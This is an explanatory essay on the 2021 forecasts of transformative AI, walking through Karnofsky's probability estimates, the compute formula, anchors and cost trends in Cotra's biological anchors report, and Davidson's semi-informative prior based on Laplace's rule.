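# The 2021 forecasts of transformative AI: what they rested on and how they have aged

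## What did the 2021 forecasts say, and about what event?

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In August 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, began publishing a series of essays on when to expect it. In *AI Timelines*, which summed up the essays, Karnofsky estimated that TAI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

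Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) and led it for many years before leaving in 2024, according to its *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*. Open Philanthropy wanted a forecast because it had money to give away. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) had put the chance of TAI within 20 years at 10% or more, which is where the year 2036 comes from. He wrote that the organisation would probably have kept the risks of AI on its list without that belief, but that the belief was important to ranking them so high.

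The 2016 figure rested largely on private conversations with three friends who were AI researchers: Dario Amodei (now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He conceded that outsiders had little reason to find this convincing. When he and his colleagues took the idea to AI researchers and economists, they couldn't state it precisely enough for anyone to refute it. So Open Philanthropy's staff wrote the arguments out as long technical reports and commissioned outside experts to review most of them. The most influential was *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there (Cotra 2020). Cotra credits discussions with Amodei and another technical advisor, Paul Christiano, but takes sole responsibility for the conclusions. The 2016 figure and the 2020 model therefore drew on overlapping groups of people.

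### Three names for advanced AI

In the 2021 essays TAI is "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". The 2016 essay is firmer. Its short definition is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky then added a longer version, which a system can satisfy by any of three routes:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
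- It could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as a sufficiently advanced surveillance or weapons system might be.

The short definition requires that the world actually change, whereas the first two routes require only that a system be *able* to do certain work. A company could therefore meet them with a machine that had not yet changed anything outside its own laboratory. Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought that anything meeting the longer one would quite likely meet the shorter.

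People also tend to take the term to mean something smaller than he intended. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complained that most readers took it for the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk. He charted six measures of human welfare and power across recorded history to show that the first Industrial Revolution dwarfed both world wars and the Black Death. World output grew by roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 and 1% a year after 1850. Another tenfold acceleration from today's 2–3% would mean 20–30% a year, enough to double the economy in less than four years. But the world economy grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, far more than between 1760 and 1840, so a determined critic could say that ordinary software has already brought about a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*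 (2019) also raises the worry that writers were applying the one term to changes of very different size.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky chose to forecast one kind of TAI, a system or collection of systems that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He called it PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". He reasoned that the number of human minds limits how fast new ideas arrive, and that AI would remove this limit if it could replace those minds and also find cheaper ways to make more of itself.

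The forecasts also use two other terms. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the survey that Karnofsky relied on, it means that machines, unaided, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

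A system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did would be TAI. If it could not teach a class or settle a lawsuit, it would be neither AGI nor HLMI. Software that could do any desk job at a human's wage but could not lay bricks would be AGI but not HLMI, because HLMI includes physical tasks. If governments kept that software switched off, it would also not be TAI under the short definition.

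### Training, FLOP and median dates

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers that start out random. In Karnofsky's example from *Forecasting transformative AI*, engineers teach a network to tell dogs from cats by showing it a labelled photograph, letting it guess, and then adjusting the numbers to make the right answer slightly more likely next time. Training repeats these steps over a great many examples.

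The loop consists of arithmetic. Each addition or multiplication of two numbers is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. (Speed is measured in FLOP per second.) A simple network with a million adjustable numbers needs about two FLOP per number to process one example and about four more to work out the adjustments, so training it on a million examples takes around six trillion FLOP. This total is called training compute. Bigger networks and harder tasks require more of it, which costs more in chips and electricity. Cotra based her forecast on training compute. The research group Epoch AI describes her framework as treating compute as a key bottleneck, so that a measurable quantity can stand in for the much vaguer question of when TAI will come.

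The forecasts are cumulative, so a 50% chance "by 2060" includes the 10% chance by 2036. Taking "more than 10%" as 10%, Karnofsky put about 40 percentage points on the years 2037 to 2060, about 17 on the rest of the century, and the remaining third on later or never. His median date was 2060, meaning he gave a 50% chance that TAI would arrive by then. The median is a poor guess at the actual year, because 40 points spread over 24 years averages less than two points a year. If 2036 were to pass without TAI and nothing else were learned, the same forecast would imply a 44% chance by 2060, since 40 of the remaining 90 points fall between 2037 and 2060.

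These probabilities are degrees of belief, as Davidson stressed about his own. If TAI arrived in 2030, that would not refute a forecast of "10% by 2036", because things with a 10% chance do happen, but it would favour a rival forecast of 40%.

### Where the totals came from

Karnofsky's summary table in *AI Timelines* sorts the evidence into "probability estimates" and "burden of proof". The probability estimates come from two sources. The first is a survey of 352 AI researchers, published in 2017 by Katja Grace and colleagues, from which Karnofsky took a chance of about 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. The second is Cotra's report, which estimates the cost of training a model of about the human brain's size and when somebody could afford it. It gives more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Davidson's report comes under "burden of proof". Davidson considered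 only how much effort had gone into AI and the fact that this effort had not yet produced AGI, and arrived at 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

The three rows give forecasts of different events: HLMI in the survey, TAI in Cotra's report, and AGI in Davidson's. Karnofsky acknowledged this in footnotes. HLMI and AGI are mostly harder to reach than TAI, so those two rows should, if anything, understate the chance of TAI. He did not think the difference mattered much.

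The 2036 figures reveal little about which source most influenced Karnofsky's estimate, because 8%, "more than 10%" and 20% are all close to his own number, which he had held since 2016. The later dates are more informative. A plain average of the three sources would give a little under 40% by 2060 and 57% by 2100, while Karnofsky said 50% and 67%. Combining Davidson's 20% for 2100 with the other two sources' average of 75% produces Karnofsky's figure if Davidson gets a weight of about 15%. The same calculation for 2060 gives Davidson less than 5%. Karnofsky did no such calculation. He wrote that his best guesses were similar to Cotra's and that he liked to err on the conservative side with estimates of this kind. That caution may fully explain why his figure for 2100 was 67% and hers was 80%.

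The survey also carried less weight than its place in the table suggests. Researchers gave much later dates when the question was worded slightly differently, and Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, took this as a sign that they hadn't thought very hard about it. He called the survey consistent with his view but "potentially not very informative". He found Cotra's report the most informative. Without it, the forecast would have rested on the survey and his own judgement.

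Davidson's numbers served a different purpose, which was to supply a starting probability for AGI. Many people first react to a forecast of TAI this century by thinking it too wild to believe without extraordinary proof. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, an essay on the burden of proof, Karnofsky tried to make this reaction precise. When a founder says their startup will be the next Google, listeners doubt it because very few startups become that successful, and the founder needs evidence strong enough to overcome that low starting probability. Karnofsky found Davidson's probabilities for AGI lower than his own, "but not much lower", and concluded that the burden of proof was not enormous.

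That is fair for 2036, but it sounds generous for 2060, where Davidson's 13% compares with Karnofsky's 50%, and for 2100, where 20% compares with two thirds. Going from 13% to 50% raises the odds from about 0.15 to 1, which requires further evidence that is about seven times more likely if AGI arrives by 2060 than if it doesn't. For 2100 the factor is eight. Ordinary evidence is sometimes that strong. If the starting probability had been one in a thousand, the factor would have been about a thousand, and no forecast built on guesses about the brain could have provided evidence that strong. So Karnofsky's conclusion holds up if one accepts Davidson's starting point.

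Karnofsky used two studies of economic growth in the same way, to answer the objection that the world does not change that fast. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson asked whether the world economy might grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100, and judged both explosive growth and stagnation plausible. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* extends the long-run acceleration of economic history forward and projects explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, but cautions against reading the dates closely. Karnofsky still granted part of the objection, writing that the steadiness of recent growth made him especially sceptical of forecasts of TAI by 2036 or sooner.

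### A forecast without a field

Karnofsky acknowledged the weakest part of his position, which was that no field of experts studied the question. The reports drew on neuroscience, growth economics, the philosophy of probability and the history of technology, and no job or credential covered all of these. He argued that relying on AI researchers would be like asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. AI researchers know part of the picture, he thought, but forecasting is a different activity from building. He agreed with critics that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. He also disclosed that many of the reports came from the organisation he ran. Of the three sources with probabilities in the table, all but the survey came from that organisation.

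His three reasons for acting on the forecast anyway included that waiting for a mature field could take decades. He feared something like a slow-motion version of the COVID-19 pandemic, when anyone who followed the numbers could see early reason for alarm while institutions waited for something familiar. This reasoning is persuasive only to someone who already thinks there is a fair chance of TAI soon, though on Davidson's figures alone that chance was not negligible.

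His second reason was that publishing a claim is a good way to find out what is wrong with it. Outside reviewers had raised significant disagreements but nothing he considered fatal, and he was more confident after the reviews than before. He recognized that the people with the best rebuttals might find the whole subject too silly to bother with, and he wanted to draw them out by making the hypothesis better known.

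Karnofsky's last reason was that someone who refuses every claim that lacks an expert consensus will never be among the first to notice anything important. He thought a lack of consensus should make people search hard for a flaw in the claim. If they had searched as far as was practical and found none, he didn't think the lack of consensus should stop them from acting, and he accepted that this carried some risk of self-delusion.

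## How did the biological anchors report turn brain computation into a date?

Cotra's biological anchors report, Karnofsky's main source, relies on two calculations. Cotra first estimated how much compute a developer would have needed in 2020, with that year's algorithms, to train a "transformative model". Epoch AI summarizes this as a single AI system that would amount to TAI if its owners ran many copies of it. She then estimated when somebody would be able to pay to train one.

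Ajeya Cotra modeled transformative AI as the product of one giant training run because one can try to estimate what such a run would cost. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 walk-through of the report on a widely read blog, she found it more plausible that many AI systems would transform the economy together, as many separate inventions did in the Industrial Revolution. The cost of a single run is a rough upper bound on the cost of reaching transformative AI, since developers will presumably take a cheaper route if they find one. She also saw arguments for calling it a lower bound, and compromised by using it as her central estimate.

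### From the brain to an artificial model

The calculation starts with how much computing the human brain does. Joe Carlsmith, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, had just studied this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other, and each one fires between once every ten seconds and twice a second. If 10¹⁵ synapses each fire about once a second, and each firing counts as one FLOP, the brain runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Carlsmith gave a wide range, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and Astral Codex Ten notes that he relied partly on what most experts had told him.

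Cotra took 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as her central estimate of the brain's computation and assumed that an artificial model would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶. Her technical advisor Paul Christiano had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions typically use 10 to 1,000 times more energy. She also compared AI systems with animals whose brains do a similar amount of computing. This meant asking whether a program that plays the video game StarCraft is about as impressive as a honeybee, a question that Astral Codex Ten admitted it did not understand.

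Cotra also needed the model's size, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Typical networks in 2020 used between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter to process each piece of input. To keep up with human speech, reading and reflexes, a model would need to process between 0.1 and 10 pieces a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra expected developers to aim for the lower end, because smaller models need less data, and she centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time.

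### The formula for training compute

To get from the size of a model to the cost of training it, she used this equation:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

*F* is the number of FLOP the model does per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process what a person takes in during one second. For text, this means three or four words, whether the computer processes them in a second or a millisecond. *H* is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience, in subjective seconds, a model must process to learn whether a change to it helped or hurt. The last term, *KP*^α, is the number of these stretches of experience that training requires. *P* is the number of parameters, α sets how quickly the need for experience grows with the size of the model, and *K* is a scaling constant.

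Cotra treated *K* and α as uncertain, but she set them at 1,700 and 0.8 in a worked example about a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can. She guessed that it would need a "brain" bigger than a bee's and smaller than a mouse's, with 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and three billion parameters. Since people take hours to get good at a new game, she set the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. Three billion to the power 0.8 is about 38 million, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 65 billion hour-long stretches of play. At 10¹¹ FLOP per second, those take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. (Her printed calculation has 10¹¹ where the parameter count belongs, but only three billion produces her answer.) At the 2020 price of roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the training would cost $200 million. She thought the cost was enough to explain why nobody had trained such a model.

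With an α of 0.8, a model ten times larger needs about six times as many stretches of experience. Each stretch also takes ten times as much compute to process, because *F* grows along with *P*. A tenfold change in her guess about how an artificial model compares with a brain therefore changes training compute about sixtyfold, which makes that guess more important than it looks.

With the same values of *K* and α, a transformative model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ stretches of experience, or roughly two per parameter. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, training then takes 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP for every second of horizon. A one-year horizon therefore requires about 30 million times as much computation as a one-second horizon.

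### How long is the effective horizon?

Cotra called the effective horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought it could plausibly be anywhere from one subjective second to several subjective years. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the idea with a slot machine player, who learns within a second whether a pull paid off, and a company founder, who may wait ten years for a result.

The horizon can be much shorter than the task. To handle a customer service call, which lasts several minutes, a model mostly has to learn to produce sensible English, and it can get feedback on that at every word. A match of Dota 2, a team combat game, takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program learned to beat people with a horizon of only about two minutes because its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

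Cotra argued for long horizons on the grounds that a model that could take over any job, or do the hardest parts of science, would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Standard training is far less efficient. DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, played for the equivalent of 400,000 years, while professional players train for a few years. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any language-based job. Cotra doubted that researchers would hand-design a learning method as efficient as a human's. She thought they would have to use ordinary training to find a model with its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning. Natural selection seems to have done something like this with animals over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting months or years. So by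 default, it might take months or years of experience to tell which of two similar models learns better.

She also listed ways around this. Human teachers can reward behaviour now that will pay off much later, as parents do with homework and tooth-brushing. A model might learn to reason in single steps and then chain them together. Some skills carry over from short problems to long ones; for example, a model that has learned the rules of addition can add numbers of any length. And there may be little to learn that is both long-range and complicated, in which case a few long examples would be enough.

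If training needs a mixture of short-horizon and long-horizon examples, the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. Cotra tried a simple version in which a fixed fraction of the data has a one-second horizon, the same fraction of what remains has a ten-second horizon, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. She began the project inclined to think that long-horizon data would account for most of the training computation, and finished it very uncertain. She noticed that people's intuitions about this explained much of their disagreement about when TAI would come.

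Since she couldn't settle on a value, she divided the possibilities into three ranges, each covering a factor of a thousand:

- The short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds.
- The medium horizon runs from there to about 12 days, with a median of roughly nine hours.
- The long horizon runs from there to 32 years, with a median of about a year.

Each range became a separate biological anchor. All three anchors assume a model built like the neural networks of 2020 and somewhat bigger than a brain.

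### Three other anchors

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds (about 32 years) does 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind had used for AlphaStar. Cotra thought this far too low and multiplied it by a thousand, partly because babies may be born with knowledge that evolution supplied, such as what a face looks like. Christiano's comparisons of artefacts with nature also influenced this step. He had found that artefacts do worse on cost to make, by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, than on energy use.

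For the evolution anchor, she estimated all the computation done by our ancestors' nervous systems since the first neurons appeared some 600 million years ago, or about 10¹⁶ seconds. Very small animals are so numerous that together they do about as much computing as the large-brained ones, so she took the average ancestor to be roughly a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second. With 10²¹ of them alive at any moment, the total comes to 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period. She had spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She thought it obvious that engineers could improve on evolution, for example by using smaller populations, but left the figure unchanged because she might also have missed computation elsewhere.

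The genome anchor assumes a model that does as much computation as a brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The genome holds about 750 million bytes, so Cotra set *P* at 750 million, kept *F* at 10¹⁶ and used horizons of one to 32 years. The rationale is that evolution searched among compact recipes for brains, and engineers might do the same. She doubted that they could find such a design quickly, because it would have to do millions of FLOP per parameter, and existing networks did at most 100. Her video game example also counts against this anchor. If the size of a mouse's genome determined how much training was needed to learn to learn games, the training run would have cost less than $3 million, and somebody would probably have managed it by 2020. She still gave the anchor some weight, because the genome might indicate how much of an ordinary network's training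 has to involve long horizons.

### Medians and weights

For each anchor, Cotra estimated a range of possible compute requirements, often many orders of magnitude wide, and then lowered the probability of the smallest. If 10²³ FLOP were enough to train a transformative model, AlphaStar's training run would have produced one, and it didn't. If 10²⁵ were enough, a rich company could have made a fortune by spending a little more, and none had. Cotra set the probability of anything below 10²³ to zero and reduced the probability of figures between 10²³ and 10²⁷, with smaller reductions for higher figures. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, moving its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸, and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. It hardly affected the others.

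The medians and weights in Cotra's July 2020 text differ slightly from those in the summary that Epoch AI published in 2022 with her feedback.

| Anchor | Median FLOP, Cotra | Weight, Cotra | Median FLOP, Epoch AI | Weight, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
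| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All of them too low | – | 10% | – | 10% |

The medians probably differ because of rounding. Each horizon is a thousand times longer than the one before and nothing else in the formula changes, so the medians for the short, medium and long horizons should be about 3 × 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 3 × 10³⁷. Both columns are close to these values. Putting the central values into the formula by hand gives answers roughly seven times higher, such as 2 × 10³⁵ for the medium horizon. Cotra used a computer program to multiply whole probability distributions, which can easily shift a median by that much. The different weights move five percentage points between the short and long horizons, which has little effect on the median date.

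Cotra set the weights by judgement, starting with the anchor that required the most computation. She gave a 90% chance that evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough, and could see someone defending 75% but not 50%. AlphaStar could do much more than the earliest animals, even though its whole training run used less computation than she estimated our ancestors' nervous systems did in one second. She then gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less computation would be enough, calling the long-horizon anchor a "naive default" that errs on the conservative side. She put 35% on the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together. The medium horizon got the most weight because she expected the tricks for shortening horizons to work partly, reducing them from months to hours or days but perhaps not to seconds.

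### When could somebody afford it?

At 2020 prices, the training compute in the medium-horizon anchor would have cost $3 × 10¹⁷, or 300,000 trillion dollars. Karnofsky estimated the cost at roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. TAI can arrive this way only if that cost falls and budgets grow. The report projects three trends from 2025 to 2100.

The report assumes that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, so a dollar that bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 buys 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025. Recent data at the time suggested a slower halving time of three to four years. Rose Hadshar, who worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to compare the report's inputs with other people's forecasts, quotes the reasons for the faster figure. The earlier, faster trend had lasted much longer and had survived changes in the type of hardware, a new Nvidia chip looked better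 than the slower trend implied, and designing chips specifically for AI might bring a one-off sixfold gain. The report also assumes that prices stop falling at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, which they would reach in the late 2070s.

The biological anchors report assumes that the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, up from a few million in 2020, which requires spending to double about every six months. After that, spending doubles every two years. In the passages that Hadshar quotes, the report supports this by arguing that a company could spend about $100 billion on a run by 2040 if it expected the run to produce a transformative model. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and each could perhaps borrow 10% to 50% of its market value. Doubling every two years actually gives $181 billion in 2040, so the $100 billion figure is a loose rounding.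 Once spending reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP, it grows only as fast as that economy, at 3% a year. The precedents are the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP in total, and the Apollo programme, which cost 3.6%, each spread over several years.

Algorithms also improve, so the same result takes less computation. The main source is Hernandez and Brown (2020), *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They took six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The newest model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. They also cited commercial software for a class of optimisation problems, where the time needed on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months for two decades. The only other systematic source was Grace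 (2013), *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Christiano read those results as halving times of 13 to 36 months.

The report assumes that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed to train a transformative model every two to three years, slower than the 16 months in Hernandez and Brown. One reason is that researchers can optimise directly for a benchmark like image recognition, but not for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also need progress on several problems at once, such as vision, language and motor control. The report also caps the total gains, and the cap differs between anchors. Hadshar quotes the reasoning that if the requirement is already as low as the lifetime anchor has it, there can't be much waste left for researchers to remove.

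### Working out the dates

In 2025, $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The short-horizon anchor, using Epoch AI's median of 10³² FLOP, requires 250,000 times as much, or about 18 doublings. Cheaper chips provide 0.4 of a doubling a year and higher spending provides 0.5. If better algorithms halve the requirement every two years, they add another 0.5. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, then doubles 1.4 times a year. At that rate, 18 doublings take just under 13 years, so somebody could afford the training run in late 2037.

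The medium-horizon anchor, at 3 × 10³⁴, requires 75 million times the computation that $1 billion bought in 2025, or about 26 doublings. At the same pace this takes almost 19 years. But if US GDP was $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year, the largest run reaches the spending limit of 1% of GDP slightly sooner, by 2042. Spending rises slowly after that, which delays the date to early 2044.

Neither sum includes a ceiling on algorithmic gains. The table adds one, using round numbers for illustration and applying the same ceiling to every anchor. It uses Epoch AI's medians, counts algorithmic gains from 2025, and assumes they accumulate at the two-year rate until they reach the ceiling.

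| Anchor | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100 times | Ceiling of 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Short horizon | 2037 | 2037 | 2041 |
| Genome | 2040 | 2041 | 2047 |
| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2051 | 2058 |
| Long horizon | 2053 | 2070 | 2077 |
| Evolution | 2067 | after 2100 | after 2100 |

Capping algorithmic improvement at 100 times does not delay the short-horizon anchor, because a developer can afford that training run before algorithms have improved that much. It delays the medium-horizon anchor by seven years. By the 2040s spending can grow no faster than the economy, so once algorithms also stop improving, nearly all further growth in affordable computation has to come from cheaper chips. A tenfold cap delays the short-horizon anchor by four years and the medium-horizon anchor by 14.

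These dates and the weights together give a crude version of the whole forecast. With the ceiling of 100 times, the lifetime anchor contributes 5% of the probability in 2028. The short horizon brings the total to 20% in 2037, the genome anchor to 30% in 2041, and the medium horizon to 60% in 2051. The total therefore passes 50% in 2051, a year earlier than in the full model, though the match is partly luck. The full model gives every anchor a wide spread of possible requirements. For each year, it calculates the share of each spread that has become affordable, multiplies that share by the anchor's weight and adds up the results.

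The crude version does explain why the median date falls where it does. The anchors that require less compute than the medium-horizon anchor together carry 30% or 35% of the weight, depending on the version, so the total can't pass 50% until there starts to be enough compute for the medium-horizon anchor. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back from 2026, notes that dropping every anchor except the medium horizon barely changes the estimates. The strange calculations about worms and genomes had little influence on the median, though they attracted a lot of attention.

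They matter more for the end of the century. By 2100, 1% of GDP would be about $2.2 trillion, which would buy roughly 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP at the lowest price in the model. The long-horizon anchor would then require algorithms at least five times better than those of 2020, and the evolution anchor would require them to be tens of thousands of times better.

### The forecast and its stated weaknesses

The full model gives about an 8% chance that somebody can afford a transformative model before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, in Epoch AI's summary. It reaches 10% in 2031. The probability can never go above 90%, because the report assumes that if every anchor is too low, TAI won't come this century. So of the 22% left over in 2100, 10 points are that assumption and the other 12 are runs that still cost too much. Cotra gave 2050 as her own median, a round number chosen to avoid suggesting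 too much precision. (She moved it to 2040 in 2022.)

As Karnofsky pointed out, a developer that can afford a training run must still hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the model a huge number of tries at tasks like scientific research, which may be very hard, before it has TAI. The report acknowledges that its early probabilities are too high for this reason, since regulation or an unforeseen bottleneck could delay a run that somebody can afford. It also says its later probabilities are too low, because within 50 years researchers will probably have found routes to TAI other than scaling up the methods of 2020. The forecast is therefore most useful for the decades in between.

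Cotra's model kept the probability of each horizon length fixed, although she saw that the short horizon should become more probable over time. Methods for shortening horizons need infrastructure and know-how, so she thought they were more likely to get horizons down to a few minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Technical reviewers disputed horizon length most, according to Karnofsky, and some thought her treatment of it too conservative.

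Cotra acknowledged that she knew little about hardware and had not read the semiconductor industry's own forecasts or interviewed any hardware experts. She considered her price forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her numbers, and she trusted them only until about 2040.

Such errors matter more when they all push the date in the same direction. Astral Codex Ten cut the limit on spending to 0.1% of GDP, slowed economic growth and the fall in chip prices, and changed the weights. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and the blog concluded that the changes didn't do much. But it had also assumed faster algorithmic progress, with the compute required halving every 18 months, which offset part of the delay. Hadshar describes a harsher test, based on a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants included 80 "superforecasters",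 people with excellent records at predicting events. The institute put their median forecasts for prices, spending and algorithms into the model and left the anchors and their weights unchanged. The chance of TAI fell to 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, which means the median moved at least 18 years later.

Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. She expected many readers to want a different number. She assumed a slower rate than the one in Hernandez and Brown, which makes a large difference. With no ceiling on progress, the medium-horizon run becomes affordable in 2040 if the compute it needs halves every 16 months, in 2044 if it halves every two years, and in 2048 if it halves every three. Astral Codex Ten later blamed the algorithmic progress estimate more than any other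 input for a median that now looks about 20 years too late.

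## What can be inferred from decades of failure to build general AI?

Cotra's forecast depends on guesses about brains, horizons and algorithms, any of which could be badly wrong. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) examined how much one could say about AGI without such guesses. He imagined someone isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which most people treat as the start of AI research. Once a year this person learns how much work and computing power has gone into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asked what probability this person should give in 2021 to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

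Davidson called his answer, the 8% in Karnofsky's table, a semi-informative prior. A prior is the probability someone holds before looking at the detailed evidence, and this one is "semi-informative" because Davidson added only general knowledge of how long ambitious technologies take to develop.

### Laplace's rule

The simplest way to get an answer is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose all you know is that it has risen on each of the *N* days so far. Three sunrises in a row don't justify certainty about a fourth, even though the sun has risen on 100% of past days. Laplace assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that at the start every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *N* sunrises, the probability of another is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), as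 if you had seen one day with a sunrise and one without before you began to count.

Laplace's rule can be applied to AGI by treating each year of research as a trial. Every trial has failed, and by 2020 there had been 64. Under the rule, the chance that the next year also fails is 65/66, and the chance that all 16 years to 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Most of the terms cancel, leaving 65/81, or about 80%, so the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

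Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule, applied in 1956 before any failures, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly, and people knew this in 1956. A forecaster who starts out this optimistic is still too optimistic after 64 failures. The rule's answer also depends on the length of each attempt. If an attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of AGI in the first decade rises to 99%.

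### Four adjustable inputs

Davidson kept the idea of repeated attempts, which he called trials, and let four things vary:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the very first trial.
- The number of virtual successes sets how firmly one holds to that first guess as failures come in.
- The start date is the year from which failures count.
- The trial definition is the amount of effort that makes up one trial, such as a year of research.

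If the first-trial probability is 1/*X* and there are *v* virtual successes, then after *n* failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is

$$\frac{1}{X + n/v}$$

Laplace's rule sets *X* to 2 and *v* to 1, with the imaginary sunrise as the one virtual success. To choose *v*, Davidson asked which reactions to failure seemed sensible. Suppose your estimate starts at 1 in 100 and you then see 50 years of failure. With one virtual success, it drops to 1 in 150. With a tenth of one, it drops to 1 in 600, which he thought was an overreaction. With ten, it drops only to 1 in 105. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1, and mostly used 1.

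With one virtual success, the next trial fails with probability (*X* + *n* − 1)/(*X* + *n*). When *m* such fractions are multiplied together they cancel as before, so the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

$$1 - \frac{X+n-1}{X+n+m-1} = \frac{m}{X+n+m-1}$$

Davidson's central first-trial probability was 1 in 300. After 64 failures, the formula gives AGI a 16/379, or 4.2%, chance of arriving in the next 16 years. The same inputs imply that in 1956 AGI had a 25% chance of arriving within a century and a 50% chance within 299 years.

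Under the formula, the long record of failure greatly lowers the estimate of someone who expected AGI quickly, but barely changes that of someone who expected it to take centuries. Sixty-four failures reduce Laplace's annual chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66, but they reduce a starting chance of 1 in 300 only to 1 in 364, and one of 1 in 1,000 only to 1 in 1,064. Davidson concluded that failure alone can't justify a probability for 2036 much below 5%. A lower figure requires believing that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

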